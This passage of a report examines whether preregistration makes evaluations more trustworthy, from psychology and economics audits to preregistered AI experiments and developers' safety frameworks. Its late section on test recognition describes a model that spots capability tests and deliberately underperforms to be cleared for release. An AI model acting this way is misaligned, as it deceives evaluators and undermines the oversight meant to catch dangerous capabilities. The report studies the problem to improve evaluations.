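But the two groups differed in more than preregistration. The unregistered papers dated from as far back as 1912, although Schäfer and Schwarz found no trend in effect sizes over time. More seriously, 55 percent of the preregistered studies were replications. Schäfer and Schwarz cite a large replication project in which the average effect fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications, so replications alone could account for much of the gap. Sixteen of the preregistered studies were registered reports, so the comparison is an even less direct test of ordinary preregistration.

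The gap in effect size also depended on the study design. In studies that compared separate groups of people, the median effect was 0.12 with preregistration and 0.34 without it. In studies that measured the same people more than once, the medians were 0.31 and 0.38. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that the gap was smaller in repeated-measures studies because they usually have more statistical power, which leaves less room for bias.

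*Preregistration in practice*, by Van den Akker and colleagues, excluded registered reports and paired each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered one from the same year that cited many of the same works. The average share of positive results was 69 percent in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, averaging 0.29 against 0.36, but chance could explain the difference. The preregistered studies did not have significantly fewer serious statistical errors, though such errors were rare in both groups.

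The preregistered studies were better prepared. Researchers had calculated the sample size they needed in 55 percent of them and in 23 percent of the others, and the median samples were 216 and 116 people. Larger samples should detect more real effects, and those extra positive results could have hidden a drop in false positives. But van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference when they adjusted for sample size.

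The counting method may have hidden a difference between preregistered and unregistered studies. For preregistered studies, the researchers looked up the result for each registered hypothesis. Unregistered studies have no such list, so the researchers counted nearly every result in the results section. Minor results are probably positive less often than the main one, so including them would lower the rate of positive results measured for unregistered studies. The estimate is also imprecise. If 68 percent is the right figure for unregistered studies, the 99 percent confidence interval allows a rate of roughly 55 to 79 percent for preregistered ones. That rules out a gap as large as the one for registered reports, but not a smaller improvement that would still be fairly useful.

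Toth and colleagues (2021), cited by van den Akker and colleagues, did find a difference in matched psychology studies. Results supported 48 percent of the hypotheses in preregistered studies and more than 60 percent in the others. The preregistered group included registered reports, which may have lowered its rate.

The most recent evidence comes from sports science, where Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 papers published in 19 journals in 2024. Only 201 of the studies were preregistered, and 134 of those stated a hypothesis.

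| Result for the hypothesis | Preregistered (134 papers) | Not preregistered (1,072 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Partly supported | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Not supported | 28.4% | 14.8% |

Bennett and colleagues found an 11-point difference in full support, and they had treated a difference of about 10 points as meaningful when they planned their sample. They still call the difference negligible, based on a standard measure of association. The share of papers that reported a failed hypothesis also nearly doubled. Preregistration is therefore associated with a modest difference in this field, though the comparison did not adjust for the kind of study. Many of the journals required registration only for clinical trials, so the two groups probably contained different types of research.

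Even this difference may be weak evidence of what a binding plan can do, because a plan can hardly stop a researcher from changing a hypothesis it doesn't contain. In 93 of the 134 preregistered papers, the hypothesis was either missing from the registration or different from the one in the paper.

### Economics trials with and without an analysis plan

In economics, the effect of registration can be studied separately from that of a detailed plan, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information about a trial and a pre-analysis plan is optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

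They looked for two signs of bias. The first was an excess of results just past the significance threshold. If nobody is adjusting analyses or selecting results, about as many should fall just short of the threshold as just past it. The second was a higher chance of publication for significant results than for non-significant ones. They estimated the ratio of these two chances, and a ratio of 1 would mean no publication bias.

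Preregistration alone made no visible difference. Preregistered and unregistered trials had similar shares of results just past the significance threshold. Significant results were also more likely to be published than nonsignificant ones, by a factor of 1.65 for preregistered trials and 1.67 for unregistered trials. Researchers who preregistered reported more tests per article, 59 versus 48, which may mean they discarded fewer.

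Preregistered trials with an analysis plan looked better than those without one. Their share of results that narrowly passed the 5 percent threshold was about 10 percentage points lower, and their publication estimate was 1.38, compared with 2.09 for trials without a plan.

This is weaker evidence for detailed plans than it first appears. The researchers acknowledge that they had not planned the analysis in advance, and it rests on 44 articles with a plan and 39 without. The difference did not appear at the looser 10 percent threshold. Most importantly, trials with a plan had no significant advantage over unregistered trials at the 5 percent threshold. Part of the contrast therefore comes from trials registered without a plan, which looked worse than unregistered trials. Registering without a plan is unlikely to cause bias, so the groups probably differed in other ways.

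Brodeur and colleagues also checked whether the registrations described outcomes precisely, and found that about a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes the registration did not mention. They found no clear sign that precise descriptions reduced the surplus of results just past the 5 percent significance threshold. Randomised trials in economics showed little p-hacking to begin with, so any improvement would be hard to detect.

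### Which part of the format does the work

A registered report combines a dated plan, outside review of that plan and a promise to publish. Ordinary preregistration has only the first.

| Comparison | Review and promise to publish | Positive results, with the plan | Positive results, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first hypothesis | Yes | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology and health, matched by journal | Yes | 46% | 78% |
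| Parapsychology | Yes | 8% | 28% |
| Psychology, random comparison papers | 16 of 93 studies | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, matched by topic and year | No | 69% | 68% |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable because the researchers counted positive results differently. Still, the gaps are largest where the plan comes with review and a promise to publish.

The promise could produce a gap of this size without any change in how researchers analyse their data. Suppose 46 percent of all studies have a positive result, as in O'Mahony's registered reports, and every positive study appears in print. If only a fraction *q* of the null studies do, the share of positive results among published studies is

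0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54 × *q*)

This reaches 78 percent, the figure for ordinary papers, when *q* is 0.24. So if about three-quarters of null studies went unpublished, that would be enough to produce the figure without any p-hacking. To turn Scheel's 44 percent into 96 percent, about 97 percent of null studies would have to go unpublished, which is harder to believe. Some of that gap probably comes from how researchers analyse their data or word their hypotheses.

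An ordinary preregistration leaves *q* almost unchanged, because filing a plan does not commit a journal to publishing the result. This would explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no drop in positive results among preregistered studies.

The FDA judged 51 percent of all the antidepressant trials positive, and 73 percent of those published in journals. The journal articles presented 94 percent of the published trials as positive. Missing trials therefore account for roughly half of the rise from 51 to 94 percent, and misleading papers for the rest. A promise to publish could have made the missing trials public, but catching the misleading papers would have required someone to compare them with the trial plans.

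Registered reports also provide that check. After a journal accepts the plan, researchers may make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. Ordinary preregistration doesn't restrict changes in this way.

The early parapsychology format had fewer safeguards. Authors sent their plans to the journal, which promised to publish the study, but reviewers did not check the finished paper against the plan. Wiseman and colleagues also found no sign that the journal had kept or published the plans. Positive results were still rare, which suggests that a public, dated document is not essential when an editor has seen the plan and agreed to publish whatever the result.

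This evidence can't separate the effect of the journal's promise to publish from the effect of reviewing the plan, because every registered report has both. The review probably accounts for most of the improvement in design quality, as the ratings that Soderberg and colleagues collected suggest, and the promise probably accounts for most of the increase in null results. The two may also depend on each other. A journal could hardly promise to publish a study without first checking that it was worth doing, and researchers have more reason to accept criticism of their plan when publication depends on doing so.

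Guaranteed publication would reduce the temptation to seek a favorable result less for AI developers than for scientists, because a developer would still want to rule out dangerous capabilities in order to release the model. The guarantee would still be useful, because an evaluation that found a dangerous capability could otherwise go unreported, as null results can in science.

### When registration becomes compulsory

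Researchers who preregister by choice may already be more careful than their colleagues, so differences in their results may not come from preregistration. Mandatory registration reduces this problem because researchers can compare studies from before and after the rule. The best-known example is the fall in positive results among the large heart trials, though much else changed over the same years.

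Brodeur and colleagues cite two other studies of this kind. Fang and Humphreys (2015) found that the number of results near the significance thresholds in medical journals did not change after the journals began to require registration. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of a trial to favour the company that paid for it. Oostrom's result is the closer parallel to a developer testing its own model.

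Decker and Ottaviani (2023) studied pre-approval drug trials, using results that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov. Among trials that were not preregistered, the number of results jumped just past the 5 percent significance threshold, a sign of p-hacking or selective reporting. Preregistered trials showed no such jump. This looks inconsistent with Fang and Humphreys, but their data came from journals, which can still choose which results to publish after a trial is registered, while the registry does not select results in that way. The difference between preregistered and other trials may also arise because sponsors that register on time are more careful in other respects.

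A randomised experiment could answer the question more directly. A group of journals could review many plans and promise publication to a random half of those that passed, while judging the other half on the finished papers. Any difference in how often the two halves reported positive results would come from the promise. The journals could also isolate the effect of review by randomly choosing which plans to send to referees before the researchers collected data.

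Such an experiment would also address a warning from Brodeur and colleagues. Researchers who now write detailed analysis plans mostly do so by choice, and the plans might no longer be associated with credible results if everyone had to file one.

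## Preregistered experiments on AI models and the errors they left

Researchers have started to preregister experiments on AI models, which resemble dangerous capability evaluations more closely than psychology studies or drug trials do. In several experiments from 2026, readers could see where the researchers had departed from the registered plan, and the plan made it harder to pick a convenient result. But researchers also registered a benchmark that measured the wrong thing and a cutoff that almost no answer could reach. Following a plan also does not help if the evaluators fail to bring out the model's full ability, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

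### Testing a model before registering the plan

A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting volunteers cannot know how they will behave, but a researcher studying a released AI model can test it before registering. The researcher can adjust the prompt until the model gives the desired answers, then register that version. The registry's timestamp would be genuine and the paper would match the plan, even though the researcher knew the result before registering.

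As a remedy, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a study plan for a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register the prompts, settings, scoring rules and the criteria for which future models qualify. They run the study on the first qualifying model released. An outsider must be able to tell from the plan whether a new model qualifies, since a researcher could otherwise skip one that produced an unwanted result. For the same reason, the plan must specify how many unusable answers would justify moving on to the next model.

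Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, AI models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so none were. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had changed the participants' diets, so the later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

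The team ran 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models from four companies. Fourteen of the models came out before the team registered its plan on 25 March 2026, and six after. Some configurations nudged the model toward an answer, for example by describing a diet intervention as promising. Others changed only technical settings or put ten items into one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53 percent of the diary pairs.

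Of the 23 successful manipulations on the reviews, 17 (73.9 percent) failed when the team tried the same configuration on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (72.7 percent) on the diaries. On Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after registration, six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed. Even a researcher who registered the most promising configuration would have failed at least 60 percent of the time. The median wait for the next release was about ten days.

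The diary result is probably due in large part to chance. Someone tossing a coin 100 times will get 53 or more heads about 31 percent of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would have required 59 percent, which only two of the 184 usable diary results reached. About 24 percent reached 53 percent, so if a configuration's result on one model had no bearing on its result on the next, about three-quarters of the manipulations would fail to carry over. That is close to what happened. Most of the manipulations may have been chance results that any independent repeat would have exposed.

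Waiting is less likely to remove a systematic error. Putting ten reviews into each prompt produced false positives on three models in a row, at rates of 3, 3 and 13 percent. A preregistered test using that configuration would have produced the false result again.

Waiting for a new model also does little without a commitment. Four of the six models released after registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited and then searched for a convenient prompt would often have found one.

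This method suits outside evaluators, who usually cannot test a model before its release. A developer can test its own model much earlier, so it would have to register before training had produced a version worth testing. Another drawback for dangerous capability evaluations is that the method freezes prompts developed on older models, which may not bring out the new model's full ability. It helps if a prompt that produced a false result on older models stops working on the new one, but if the prompt had revealed a real capability, the evaluation may miss that capability in the new model.

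### A large registered study of safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an unusually detailed public record of a preregistered AI experiment. Companies usually test a model's safety by asking it questions directly, but customers often use it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, splits up its tasks or has a second copy check its work. Gringras tested whether the safety scores still hold inside a scaffold.

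The study tested six models on four benchmarks. These covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses across all models.

The plan called for equivalence tests with a margin of two percentage points in either direction. Two scaffolds, one that gave the model simple tools and one that added a critic, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but within the margin. Without a registered margin, an author could have presented the same numbers as evidence of harm or of safety. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points, outside the margin.

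Gringras also reported predictions that failed. In the plan, Gringras predicted that scaffolds would not affect scores on the misconceptions benchmark, but map-reduce cut them from 83.5 to 64.2 percent. Of four specific predictions about individual benchmarks, only one held up. The critic reduced sycophancy as predicted, by 2.1 points.

A public table lists nine deviations from the plan. Gringras marks four as resolved because the final version does what the plan said. The other five include adding a sixth AI model, replacing the main statistical model and checking far fewer alternative analyses than planned. A configuration error also halved the maximum length of scaffolded responses. This may have affected Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came close to the limit in 695 of 1,656 logged responses on the refusal benchmark.

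The table is incomplete. It leaves out a replaced benchmark, discussed below, and the departures from the plan in a second registered experiment. That plan called for new questions and specified the statistical tests, but Gringras reused 600 questions from the main study and did not run the tests. Gringras discloses all this elsewhere in the paper and calls the results descriptive.

Gringras also discarded 2,000 responses because they came from a different Google model than the one named in the plan. Only the records of each response could show which model had produced it, so an evaluator who registered a plan but kept no such records might never have noticed the error.

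The study also had a conflict of interest, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. With Opus excluded, the loss from map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. The conflict is stronger if AI developers use their own models to build the tests those models must pass.

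### Registering the wrong test

The study originally registered 500 questions from a published collection as its test of sycophancy, but the questions asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. A correct answer shows that the model knows something about AI, but the model has not had to resist any pressure to agree with a user.

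Gringras discovered the mistake after collecting some data and registered an addendum with new questions, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model can agree or disagree. He kept the original questions as a comparison test with no safety content. The two sets gave very different results. With the new questions, the map-reduce scaffold raised Opus 4.6's sycophancy by 16.8 points and lowered that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. With the original ones, no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score.

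The registered plan did not prevent this failure of construct validity. If Gringras had followed the original plan exactly, the paper would have reported results about sycophancy from a test of factual knowledge. Registration did make the replacement visible. Stage 1 review allows reviewers to check the questions before data collection, and a reviewer could probably have spotted the problem by reading a few of them.

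The question format caused a less obvious problem. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The model then answered the parts as open-ended questions before choosing from the options at the end. Gringras tested a version that kept the options, using 200 questions from the bias and misconceptions benchmarks. This recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from how the scaffold presented the questions.

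Gringras measured the effect of format by giving five models 220 questions in both forms. Gringras did not preregister this follow-up but fixed the design before collecting the data.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Social bias (share of unbiased answers) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
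| Common misconceptions (share of true answers) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Format also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, and Opus 4.6 did best on open-ended questions. The gaps between formats may partly reflect scoring, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while a language model judged the open-ended ones. But an evaluator has to choose a format and a scoring method, and that choice can decide the outcome. If a capability threshold were 80 percent on the general knowledge questions, these models would on average score above it in one format and below it in the other. Preregistration would stop the evaluator from switching formats after seeing the scores, but it would not show which format was closer to the real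 threat.

The uplift study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested dangerous capabilities as Gringras did not, found a similar contrast. Novices with AI models did far better than those with only the internet on short-answer biology questions and coding tasks. On a long-form virology test, the two groups scored about the same, 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without. The tests differed in more than format, so format may not explain the contrast. Still, a team that had registered only the long-form test would have found no uplift.

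### How the scoring method changed the findings

The registered plan was more useful for scoring. It specified that a language model would judge whether each response on the refusal benchmark was a refusal. An earlier version of the paper instead used software that searched for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, with a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

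Gringras compared five exploratory findings under the keyword search and the judge. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The rate at which information leaked between steps of a scaffold was 39.3 percent under the keyword search and 4.4 percent under the judge. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell 14.2 points under the keyword search but rose 3.6 points under the judge. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals was much the same under both methods.

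Because the plan named the judge, anyone who compared the plan with the earlier version could see that the keyword search was a deviation. Without a plan, both methods would have looked reasonable. But the plan did not stop the earlier version from appearing with the wrong scorer. The same mistake could be dangerous in a capability evaluation. If a keyword search counts a helpful answer as a refusal because the answer opens with a warning, the model will appear less capable than it is.

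### Locked plans and listed departures

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether three leading models could work out the laws of two invented worlds and of Aristotle's physics from everyday descriptions. Before each experiment, Zhang put the plan in one file, including the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts, and recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Automated checks compared the file with its hash and rejected unrecorded edits. Zhang had to put any later correction in a new version with its own hash and keep the old one.

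The locked plan kept a wrong prediction on record. In the hardest world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second, and Zhang expected the models' most common mistake to be attributing the shrinkage to a hidden quantity such as energy. Only one of the eight first-stage failures fit that prediction. More often, the models failed to see that a single rate applied to everything.

The plan's scoring rules also had a gap. Zhang banned words such as "density" to catch models that relied on ordinary physics, but the ban didn't cover "denser", which one model used. A human check caught this. The plan called for that check whenever two AI judges disagreed on more than 25 percent of the answers. A fixed scoring rule is safer when the plan also specifies who will examine the cases the rule handles badly.

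A hash can show that a file has not changed, but not what the researcher did before creating the file. Zhang tested models that had already been released, so readers have to trust that nobody tried the questions on those models first.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, also recorded a hash of the prompt and listed every deviation from the plan. The study compared two open models with versions that another developer had modified to refuse fewer requests. Each model predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, for 21,600 decisions in total. The modified versions predicted rises more often, by 12.2 points in one pair and 7.4 in the other, which confirmed the first of three registered predictions.

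Fafuła also predicted that the original models would express low confidence more often than the modified ones. The plan defined low confidence as 0.45 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In all four models, at most 0.2 percent of decisions fell that low, so the measure was almost useless. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a cutoff of 0.60 and labelled the analysis exploratory. In one pair of models, the result at that cutoff was the opposite of the prediction.

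A pilot with the same models would probably have revealed the problem. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a capability threshold. If the scoring rule is so strict that even a dangerous model could hardly reach the threshold, every model will pass as safe, and preregistration will make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

The remaining prediction was that the modified models would express less doubt when explaining their decisions. The plan required a fixed list of words that signal doubt, but Fafuła wrote the list only after the run and therefore treated this result as exploratory too. The result depended on the list. Both modified models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty". When the list also included words such as "although", the modified model used more of the listed words than the original in one pair and fewer in the other.

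Fafuła also threw out and repeated a run of 5,400 decisions because a faulty template had garbled the instructions to one model. The evidence of the fault came from checking the exact text the model had received, so the reason for the rerun did not depend on the results. An evaluator who reruns a dangerous capability evaluation should be able to produce the same kind of evidence.

### A registered trial with human volunteers

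Researchers can register a long study in stages, as Hong and colleagues did with their laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI models among 153 novices. The team registered the trial before participants began. They registered the detailed statistical analysis after the trial had started, but before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant was in. An ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment.

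Waiting let the team adapt the analysis to conditions in the laboratory, and because it was blinded, the team probably could not have used the delay to favour either group. But even blinded researchers can estimate what size of difference a trial can detect if they know the total number of successes. This trial ended with nine, which would have had to split at least eight to one between the groups for the difference to be significant by a standard exact test. A blinded team that wanted to find no uplift could see that its trial would detect only a large difference and decide not to extend it. There is no sign that this happened here, but a plan could prevent it by stating when the researchers must recruit more people or make the tasks easier.

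The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the models. The funders advised on parts of the design, and two of them had a representative on the advisory board, but they had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. Their lack of authority matters because the design determined the tasks, which largely determined how much uplift the trial could find.

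Even a perfectly run trial measures performance only on the safe tasks it includes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to check whether such tasks are good substitutes for dangerous ones. Researchers would describe tasks by their shared features, then test whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. They suggest, as an example, that an adequate prediction would explain at least 25 percent of the variation in performance on new tasks. This is a modest standard, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Researchers would still have to judge whether results from safe tasks apply to dangerous ones.

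Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI model alone, as well as people with and without it. If the model completes a task easily by itself but novices using it fail, the obstacle may be their lack of practice with the model, which a determined attacker could overcome. If the model also fails, the rule-out result is somewhat stronger.

### Weak elicitation

An evaluator can choose the right tasks, follow the plan and still underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 percent of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of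 them when allowed several attempts.

An evaluator who had registered the original set-up and a threshold of 20 percent would have confidently cleared the model. Running more tasks would have made this worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Statistical rules such as the exact bound can't make up for a test that is too weak, because they only account for chance.

Evidence suggests that published research often understates what current AI can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the language models tested in papers on fields such as medicine, law and education with the best model publicly available at the time. They used an index that combines results from many capability tests. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was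 growing by about four points a year.

Most papers did not report when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The index also reflects which model the researchers chose, rather than how well they used it. A more direct sign of weak reporting on elicitation is that only 21.2 percent of the full articles on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. That mode lets a model work through a problem before answering. Without knowing the setting, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the researchers' choices.

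Small weaknesses in elicitation can compound in anyone's tests, including those of AI developers. These papers are mostly academic, and developers have better access to their own newest models. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine separate aspects of a test, such as tools, prompts and reasoning time. If each independently brings out 95 percent of what it could, the whole test brings out only 63 percent of the model's ability.

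Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody can show that better elicitation is impossible. They accept that a weaker claim is possible in principle when the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then only have to outperform the likely attackers. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it further on the task. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the evaluations of 2024 met even this weaker standard.

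The argument does not work for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Such a model could use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out, so outperforming human attackers would prove little.

A registered plan can require a set amount of effort on elicitation, but evaluators can spend the required hours without much imagination. A rigid plan could also discourage them from using a better method they discover halfway through. A late change that brings out more of the model's real ability makes it harder to clear a dangerous model, so it is much less worrying than one that lowers the score.

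### Models that recognise a test

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that does this when tested for hacking ability. Its developer might then release it without adequate safeguards.

A larger sample does not help here either. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the tasks when it tries, but recognises 80 percent of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will solve about 12 percent overall. With a threshold of 20 percent, the exact rule from the earlier worked example would clear this model 69 percent of the time on 100 independent tasks, and almost every time on 1,000.

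A model's answers can depend on the apparent situation even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Gringras cites IatroBench, a medical benchmark that presented the same clinical cases as if either a patient or a doctor were asking. All five models that could be compared gave less information to the apparent patient. Responding to who seems to be asking is different from recognising a test, but the result shows that one version of a question can fail to bring out what a model knows, so an evaluator who had registered only the patient version would have underestimated all five models.

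Further training on the task can sometimes force a model to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. It would not work for abilities that exceed those of human experts, because nobody could write the examples. Evaluators can also make it seem to a model that it could misbehave unobserved. If it misbehaves, they have learned something important, but if it behaves well, it may be trustworthy or may have recognised that it was being tested.

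Preregistration could make this problem worse if the plan is public. A plan that contains the tasks or describes them closely could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test more easily. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep registered plans for uplift studies in restricted-access repositories and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. They want to restrict access mainly to keep dangerous details from spreading, but doing so would also help keep the tasks out of training data.

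## How AI developers now plan and report dangerous capability evaluations

AI developers publish frameworks describing what they will test for and reports of what they found, but rarely a dated plan for a particular test. When they change a framework, they usually announce the change and explain it, which most of the psychologists in the audits did not do when they changed their plans. But the frameworks mostly describe thresholds in words and don't set a passing score. Outsiders also usually can't tell which test results a developer already had when it changed the wording.

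### What the public record contains

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,955 published results on 635 AI benchmarks from 30 organisations and checked what information came with them. Their records include a field for a link to a preregistration, which was empty for every benchmark.

Most results also lacked basic settings needed to run the test again. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure that the team examined, 96.5 percent lacked at least one such setting. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in many steps, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits set on the run.

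Developers documented their results less fully than outside evaluators did. In the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had published a result, the outside evaluators reported 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. For 98.2 percent of all pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5 percent limit about half the time.

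An empty preregistration field means there is no public link to a plan, but the developer may still have an internal one. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left decisions made before a run, such as protocol commitments and pilot tests, to preregistration systems and other records. Their data come largely from leaderboards and automated converters, so they may miss details that a developer put only in a long report. Most of the benchmarks measure ordinary abilities, so the figures are weak evidence about confidential tests of weapons-related abilities. They do show that published AI results almost never link to a plan that a reader could compare them with.

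### What the STREAM standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards or model cards. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Several of the standard's items would also belong in a preregistration. Under the standard, a report should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited the model's abilities and how many times they ran the test. For its overall conclusions, the developer should state what evidence would prove them wrong and whether it preregistered those conditions. The report should also state how long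 staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether anyone notably disagreed.

STREAM requires developers to state whether they preregistered, but does not require them to preregister. A developer could meet the item on ruling out a capability by reporting that any score below 20 percent rules it out, even if somebody picked that threshold after seeing a score of 17 percent. McCaslin and colleagues say they are grading the reporting and not the evaluation, so a poor evaluation can get a good grade if the developer describes it fully.

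A full description of each evaluation is still useful. McCaslin and colleagues point out that, for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI had a good reason, since it wanted a harder and more realistic test, but Gringras found that this kind of change can move scores by many points in either direction. A reader who did not know about the change would wrongly compare the new score with earlier scores from the multiple-choice version.

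If details are too dangerous to publish, the standard calls for the developer to give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and to include that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues also attribute some of the poor reporting to haste, since several teams often have to test a model and write up the results on a tight commercial schedule. They provide a three-page template to reduce the work.

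### Anthropic's first policy fixed its tests in advance

Frontier safety frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to public plans. Readers can audit them as they would a preregistration, by comparing what a developer promised with what it did.

Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It also specified evaluations in advance, for its board to approve. This was roughly equivalent to Stage 1 review, although the board oversees the company and is not an outside referee.

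Anthropic dropped this arrangement in October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. From then on, staff had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, using whatever evidence they thought best. The same revision removed two numerical rules from the testing method, one that set aside 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and one that called for a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the threshold.

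By then Anthropic had a year's experience of its own rules, and it published a list of the ones it had broken. On its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) records four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
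- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, and the company says its staff used the time to improve elicitation. The missing elicitation techniques are more worrying, because weak elicitation can lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible.

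Outsiders can recognise these as deviations only because the 2023 policy was specific. Under the looser wording that replaced it, new autonomy tasks or a missing buffer would hardly count as deviations. The audits in psychology also had trouble identifying deviations when plans were vague.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced the changes below. The third column gives what is known about the test results they had at the time.

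| Date | Change | Results at the time | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two | Two months before it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | One day before it released o3 | Persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm |
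| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | The same month it activated ASL-3 | The relevant capabilities did not warrant that protection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic turned its strictest safeguard requirements into recommendations for the whole industry | Two weeks after it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the AI research threshold | Thresholds had proved ambiguous, and one company could not meet the highest standards alone |
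| April and July 2026 | Anthropic revised its AI research threshold twice | After the Opus 4.6 judgement | To make the definition match what the company meant |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | After Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, was in use | To match the threat more closely |
| August 2026 | OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework | After early results on its Astra model | The framework no longer fitted the systems it was building |

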